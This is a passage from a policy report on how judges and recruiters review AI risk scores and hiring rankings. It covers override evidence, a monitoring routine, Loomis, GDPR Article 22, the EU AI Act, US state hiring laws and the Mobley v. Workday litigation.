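The nearest field evidence comes from child protection. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of staff who screen calls to a child welfare hotline. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. The approval requirement evidently did not stop them from correcting errors, but there was no comparison group to show how many more they would have corrected without it. By contrast, in an experiment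 by Sele and Chugunova, which Lee and colleagues also cite, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Whether fewer overrides would improve decisions depends on which ones disappear. In the mid-Atlantic city, if wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing them, the lenient overrides helped and the strict ones did harm. Asking judges for reasons only when they detain someone against advice would therefore target the harmful overrides better than asking every time they override. In a city where the lenient overrides did the harm, judges would instead need to be asked for reasons when they release someone against advice.

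Reasons can also explain departures that data alone can't. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The study did not involve any tool. They built sets of simple rules that imitated each magistrate and found that, depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of decisions did not fit any good rule. When they read the records for a sample of these decisions, all of them came from errors in the data, charges outside the county that the data did not include, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had coded.

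If a log records only "override", a reader cannot tell whether a magistrate corrected a clerk's typing error or acted on a hunch. A form with four options would show much of this difference: the data were wrong, the tool lacked a relevant fact, the reviewer disagreed about how much a fact matters, or the reviewer had an aim other than reducing risk. Reviewers may still choose whichever option attracts the fewest questions. One judge told Esthappan about using scores to justify releases, and a judge could use a form in the same way.

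### Limiting who may override

About 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the tool, so a court might let only reviewers with good records override it. Angelova and colleagues raise the question of how to constrain the least skilled judges but leave it to future research.

It is hard to identify the judges who override the tool well. The 62 judges each decided about 610 cases over three and a half years and released about 510 people. If 16% of a judge's released defendants typically get into trouble, chance alone gives that rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, while the average gap between the judges and the tool was 2.4 points. A court that ranked its judges on such records would stop some good judges from overriding and let some poor ones continue, and a new judge would have no record. Judges who knew about the ranking would also have a reason to detain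 more people, because only releases can count against them.

The benefit could still be large where reviewers differ widely. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

A court could instead restrict certain kinds of override, for example by requiring a second judge to approve any detention that goes against the AI's recommendation. This would take the second judge's time, and a second judge who sees both the score and the first judge's opinion may defer to either.

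Another option is to have the tool assess the criminal record and the judge consider only what the record leaves out. This should at least prevent the judge from counting a missed hearing twice. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was not statistically significant. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, though the tasks may have differed in other ways. Neither review shows that judges can ignore a criminal record, as this approach requires.

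### A routine for monitoring the system

With so little evidence from judges and recruiters, a court or employer that adopts any of these measures has to check the result itself. A workable routine could have five steps:

| When | What the deployer does |
|---|---|
| Three months before launch | Score every case but hide the score, and record what reviewers decide |
| First year | Choose at random who sees the advice |
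| Every case | Log the recommendation, decision, reviewer, group and reason for any override |
| Every quarter | Compare overrides by group and reviewer, and read a sample of the files |
| Every year | Check outcomes, and keep hiding the score in 5% of cases |

An employer with many recruiters can pilot AI recommendations using the staggered trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose, while a court with two commissioners has to randomise by case, as Dane County did. The number of cases needed depends on the effect the pilot is meant to detect. About 1,300 cases with the advice and 1,300 without would usually be enough to detect a rise in agreement from 70% to 75%. A court would need about 6,600 of each to detect a fall from 22% to 20% in the share of cases that end in release and a new crime.

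Deployers who don't want to withhold the tool can instead choose at random between the scores of two equally accurate models, as Lee and colleagues did. This design avoids deliberately giving some applicants a worse score, which the researchers considered unethical. It shows whether the particular score affects decisions, and it needs no outcome data.

A log of overrides should separate strict overrides from lenient ones, because they can have opposite effects. It should also give each reviewer's rates for each group, since a county's overall gap between groups can come from differences between judges. Frequent checks produce false alarms. If an employer tests 20 recruiters every month and investigates any gap that chance would produce one time in 20, it will investigate about 12 recruiters a year who treat the groups alike. With a threshold of one in 1,000, it would investigate one about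 every four years, but it would take longer to detect a real difference. A recruiter who overrides 20% of recommendations for one group and 40% for another would typically reach that threshold only after about 115 recommendations for each group.

Before drawing conclusions about the recruiter from a gap, auditors should check the files, as Manchanda and colleagues did, to see whether the data were wrong and whether the stated reason appears in the record.

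A court with enough judges can compare each judge's outcomes with the tool's at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did. An employer can go further and interview a few rejected applicants at random, using interviewers who don't know which applicants were rejected. Suppose it rejects 10,000 people, interviews 100 of them and passes 5. Between about 160 and 1,100 of the 10,000 would probably have passed. That range is wide, but without the interviews the employer would have no estimate. A court can't run the same test, because it can't release people at random when it believes they are dangerous.

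Hiding the scores in 5% of cases gives the deployer a comparison group after the pilot ends. In a court with 5,000 cases a year, that is 250 cases, enough to detect a change of about eight percentage points in how often decisions match the tool. A slower drift would take several years to detect.

Even a court or employer that follows the whole routine will miss some harms. When the tool and the judge both favour detention, there is no override to examine and no release to learn from. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, outcome checks will make releases of that group look worse than they were. An employer that doesn't know applicants' ethnicity can't compare overrides by ethnicity, and a small employer will have too few cases to compare any groups. A pilot that shows judges the scores in only some hearings can't detect a change that affects all of them. For example,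 if prosecutors start asking for more cash bail because they have seen the scores, they may also do so in hearings where the judge has not.

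## What the law expects of the human reviewer

Courts and legislators mostly treat the person who makes the final decision as protection against a faulty tool. Some laws forbid software from deciding alone, and others apply to a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment. Few require evidence that the reviewer would notice a mistake.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It concerned COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool whose developer kept its weights secret. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report in his file rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because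 of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said that he could not check how the software weighed the facts, that it compared him with a group instead of assessing him individually, and that it took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

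Every file with a COMPAS report must now carry a written warning to the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The warning must also state that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin and that it was meant for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

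These limits protect defendants only if judges can avoid giving a score too much weight. Loomis's case suggests they may not. His file already stated that risk scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison, yet the judge cited his score when refusing probation. In the European hiring experiment, professionals who were warned about discrimination followed the discriminatory tool no less than the fair one.

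The trial judge later explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. He may have been right, but people are poor at judging how much they relied on something, and he was defending his own decision. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may consider a score but not rely on it, which she defined as depending on it. Nobody can tell the difference from a single case record. Suppose judges would imprison 60 of 100 similar defendants without a high score and 70 with it. All 70 records could cite a serious crime and a long history, and nobody could pick out the ten people imprisoned because of the score. The law professor Christopher Slobogin made a similar objection in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, saying he expected a high score to make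 a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal, whatever the warnings.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stood.

### Europe's test of what the reviewer does

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company uses the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

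An employer could try to avoid the GDPR's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having a recruiter click "approve" on every recommendation. To prevent this, guidance from European data protection authorities counts human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some companies that only supply scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor rating. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Otherwise,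 the court reasoned, the woman could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to tell her.

This test depends on how a developer's customers use the score, so the same score could be an automated decision at one bank and not at another. The ruling gives no threshold. The professionals in Italy and Germany would hardly count as drawing strongly on their tool, whereas the American participants who received severely biased advice probably would. A high agreement rate alone would not prove that reviewers draw strongly on a tool. A developer who wants to know whether Article 22 applies needs its customers' records, which it may not have.

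The GDPR does not cover criminal courts' handling of criminal cases, where a separate directive has a similar rule on solely automated decisions.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about reviewers. It classes tools for recruitment, and tools that help judges to research and apply the law, as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The awareness requirement is modest, and an employer could meet its wording with a training slide. Experienced radiologists have followed wrong advice presented as coming from an AI, and no good evidence shows that awareness alone would have prevented this.

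These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for tools such as résumé rankers and court software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. No court or employer therefore had to comply with Article 14 in December 2026.

### Judges as overseers

Under the AI Act, an institution that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Courts may give this job to the judges who use the system. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) examines what judges would bring to it, including their professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, and concludes that the task is too big for them alone. Banks proposes another way to involve judges and argues that it would protect judicial values and fundamental rights more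 reliably.

The racial gap in Kentucky came mostly from differences between judges, so no judge could have found it by checking each recommendation carefully. Someone with access to all the court's records has to look for such patterns.

Guidance for American courts relies more heavily on the judge. The National Center for State Courts, which advises them, sorts uses of AI by risk, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Pretrial risk assessment and sentencing recommendations are high-risk uses that call for human review and a human final decision. Drafting opinions is a moderate-risk use that calls for active checks of accuracy. The instruction for high-risk uses is less precise, so a judge who only glances at a score before signing still meets its literal terms.

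California's SB 574, which the state Senate passed in January 2026, would bar arbitrators, who settle disputes outside court, from delegating decisions to AI. The R Street Institute describes it as the first bill to impose such a ban on judges, but the ban doesn't cover them. Under a non-binding standard adopted in 2025, California judges should check AI-generated material for accuracy and bias. A binding ban on delegation would not have prevented the errors in the two federal rulings withdrawn in 2025 because, by their own accounts, neither judge had delegated the decision.

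### When a recruiter's involvement takes a tool out of the law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates or scores across groups, much like the parity ratio. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

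The law therefore does not cover an employer that counts a score as one of five equal criteria. Yet if two candidates are level on the other four, the score decides between them, and the experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that biased advice has the most influence in such ties. Employers also judge for themselves how much weight their recruiters give the score, and the recruiters may not know this themselves.

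Compliance is hard to measure for the same reason. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool or decided that their recruiters' involvement exempted them, and an outsider can't tell which.

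Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller's office re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had checked. The auditors found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, compared with the one the agency had found.

A similar California bill, SB 7, would have barred employers in 2025 from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, and its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised bill, SB 947, in 2026. A ban on relying "solely" on software has the same weakness as Article 22 if a manager's signature is enough to satisfy it. California's privacy regulations, which businesses using such tools must follow from 1 January 2027, are stricter. They exempt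 a tool only if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

Colorado's definition is stricter still. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a reviewer to have training and the power to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". A recruiter who read only the tool's summary of a CV would not meet this definition. The last condition is sensible, but it is difficult to prove from agreement rates alone whether a reviewer has met it.

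The four sets of rules treat the same employer differently. Suppose a tool scores 500 applicants. On a plain reading, the rules would apply roughly as follows:

| Rule | Recruiter opens only the 50 top-scoring CVs | Recruiter reads all 500 and counts the score as one of five equal criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably covers the 450 unread applications | Applies only if the recruiter in practice draws strongly on the score |
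| New York City | Applies | Does not apply |
| California privacy rules | Probably cover the 450 unread applications | Do not apply if the recruiter understands the score and can depart from it |
| Colorado | Applies | Applies if the score affected the outcome |

Colorado's law reaches further because it covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, including by ranking people. But human review comes only after a rejection, if the applicant asks for it, and the employer must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a company rejects 10,000 people and 500 ask for a 15-minute review, the reviews take 125 hours. The statute does not specify whether that is reasonable, and the attorney general has to write rules on the matter.

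The start date of Colorado's law is also uncertain. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the date as 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold by October because of the suit.

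### Workday and the argument that customers decide

The main American case on who is legally responsible for a hiring tool is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its system rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday says its customers make the decisions. According to the National Law Review, Mobley points out that some rejections arrived within hours or even minutes, which suggests that nobody had read his application. But an employer can also reject people quickly without AI by using a simple rule, such as requiring a licence.

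In July 2024 the federal court in northern California allowed the case to continue. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court reasoned that Workday could be an agent of employers that delegate part of their hiring authority to its software. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

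Lin's order of 22 June 2026 is the most relevant to the human decision-maker. Workday argued that under California's employment discrimination law it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, because an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). A recruiter's final decision therefore does not automatically protect the developer. Lin also kept a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps for medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and another that treated Workday as the direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order is not a finding that the software discriminated.

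Workday has since cited the role of human decision-makers as a reason to block a group lawsuit by job applicants. In filings of 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that a court could judge its role only job by job, because each employer switches on and configures the features and the employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. A similar argument succeeded in 2011, when the US Supreme Court ruled that about 1.5 million women could not sue Walmart together, partly because local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion. The applicants answer that they are challenging the shared technology, not individual recruiters, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

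Research on reviewers shows what each side would need to prove, but it can't settle this dispute. A biased ranking could have a similar effect at many employers if recruiters follow it closely, as the American participants did. If recruiters correct it to different degrees, the effect would vary and Workday's objection would be stronger. The employers' override records would show how closely recruiters followed the ranking.

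Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most applicants get rejected anyway. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them over 40, apply for 20 jobs. If a tool shifted 5 of the older group's 10 jobs to younger applicants, the older group's rejections would rise only from 490 to 495, but the parity ratio would fall from 1 to 0.33. Workday's stronger argument is that most of the 15,000 have no proof that its AI ever scored them.

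Lin has set a hearing on both questions for 9 March 2027. She has not yet approved a class action, although ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reported that she had.

### Green and Elish on misplaced trust and blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen found that people could not tell when a risk tool was accurate, argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can do what is asked of them, when the evidence suggests they cannot. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and lets agencies and developers shift responsibility to the reviewer when something goes wrong.

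*Loomis* fits this account because the court approved a tool that nobody had validated in Wisconsin, partly because it expected judges to use their discretion. Colorado's revision of its 2024 AI act fits too. National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that the new law dropped the earlier act's duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, but kept a limited set of rights for applicants, including human review.

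The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad, however. The Dane County judge and Jobindex's recruiters did better than their tools in some respects, although most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than theirs. Showing that oversight policies cause governments to adopt bad tools is also hard, because it requires knowing what governments would have done without the policies.

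Green's remedy is still sound despite these objections. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. Because reviewers succeed in some places and fail in others, requiring local tests makes more sense than assuming everywhere that they succeed or that they fail.

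In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier described how blame moves to the nearest person. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes although the operators had limited control over the automated systems.

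A recruiter with four minutes per CV and a ranking she can't inspect is in a similar position. Albright's work on Kentucky suggests that judges may be able to share the blame by following official advice, so a rule that merely puts a person in charge could encourage deference to that advice. Colorado partly addresses this by voiding contract terms that shield a developer or employer from the cost of its own discrimination, but this divides liability between companies and doesn't change the recruiter's standing with her manager.

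### Reasons, appeals and someone to answer for the decision

There is a good case for a human decision-maker even if accuracy does not improve, because a defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal, and the public can identify who made the decision. Wisconsin law already requires a sentencing judge to explain how the facts led to the sentence. In *Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson also wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the risk tool on the record. She wrote that this would give appeal courts something to review and give the defendant and the public an explanation they could understand.

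The withdrawn rulings in New Jersey and Mississippi show the benefit of written reasons. The parties could read the orders and challenge them, and two named judges had to explain themselves to the Senate. A score without reasons would have given the lawyers much less to challenge.

The argument has limits. An appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gave, which may not mention the score's influence. Bail hearings that last a few minutes leave judges little time to give any reasons. The benefits also depend on courtroom procedures that hiring mostly lacks. Rejected applicants rarely get an explanation, and many do not know that software was involved. Experts suggest this may be why they have brought so few lawsuits, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French news report. Naming a recruiter as the decision-maker does little for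 applicants unless they can also find out how the decision was made and challenge it.

Accountability also does not require a person in every decision. An employer could let software make the first decision and have a trained reviewer hear appeals, as Article 22 allows in some cases. With 10,000 applications and 167 hours of reviewing time, the employer could spend one minute on every applicant, or 20 minutes on each of 500 who appeal. One-minute reviews risk the cursory approval that Green describes. Appeals help only applicants who know they can appeal and do so, and they may not be the people the tool treated worst. The employer could check this by also reviewing a random sample of applicants who did not appeal.
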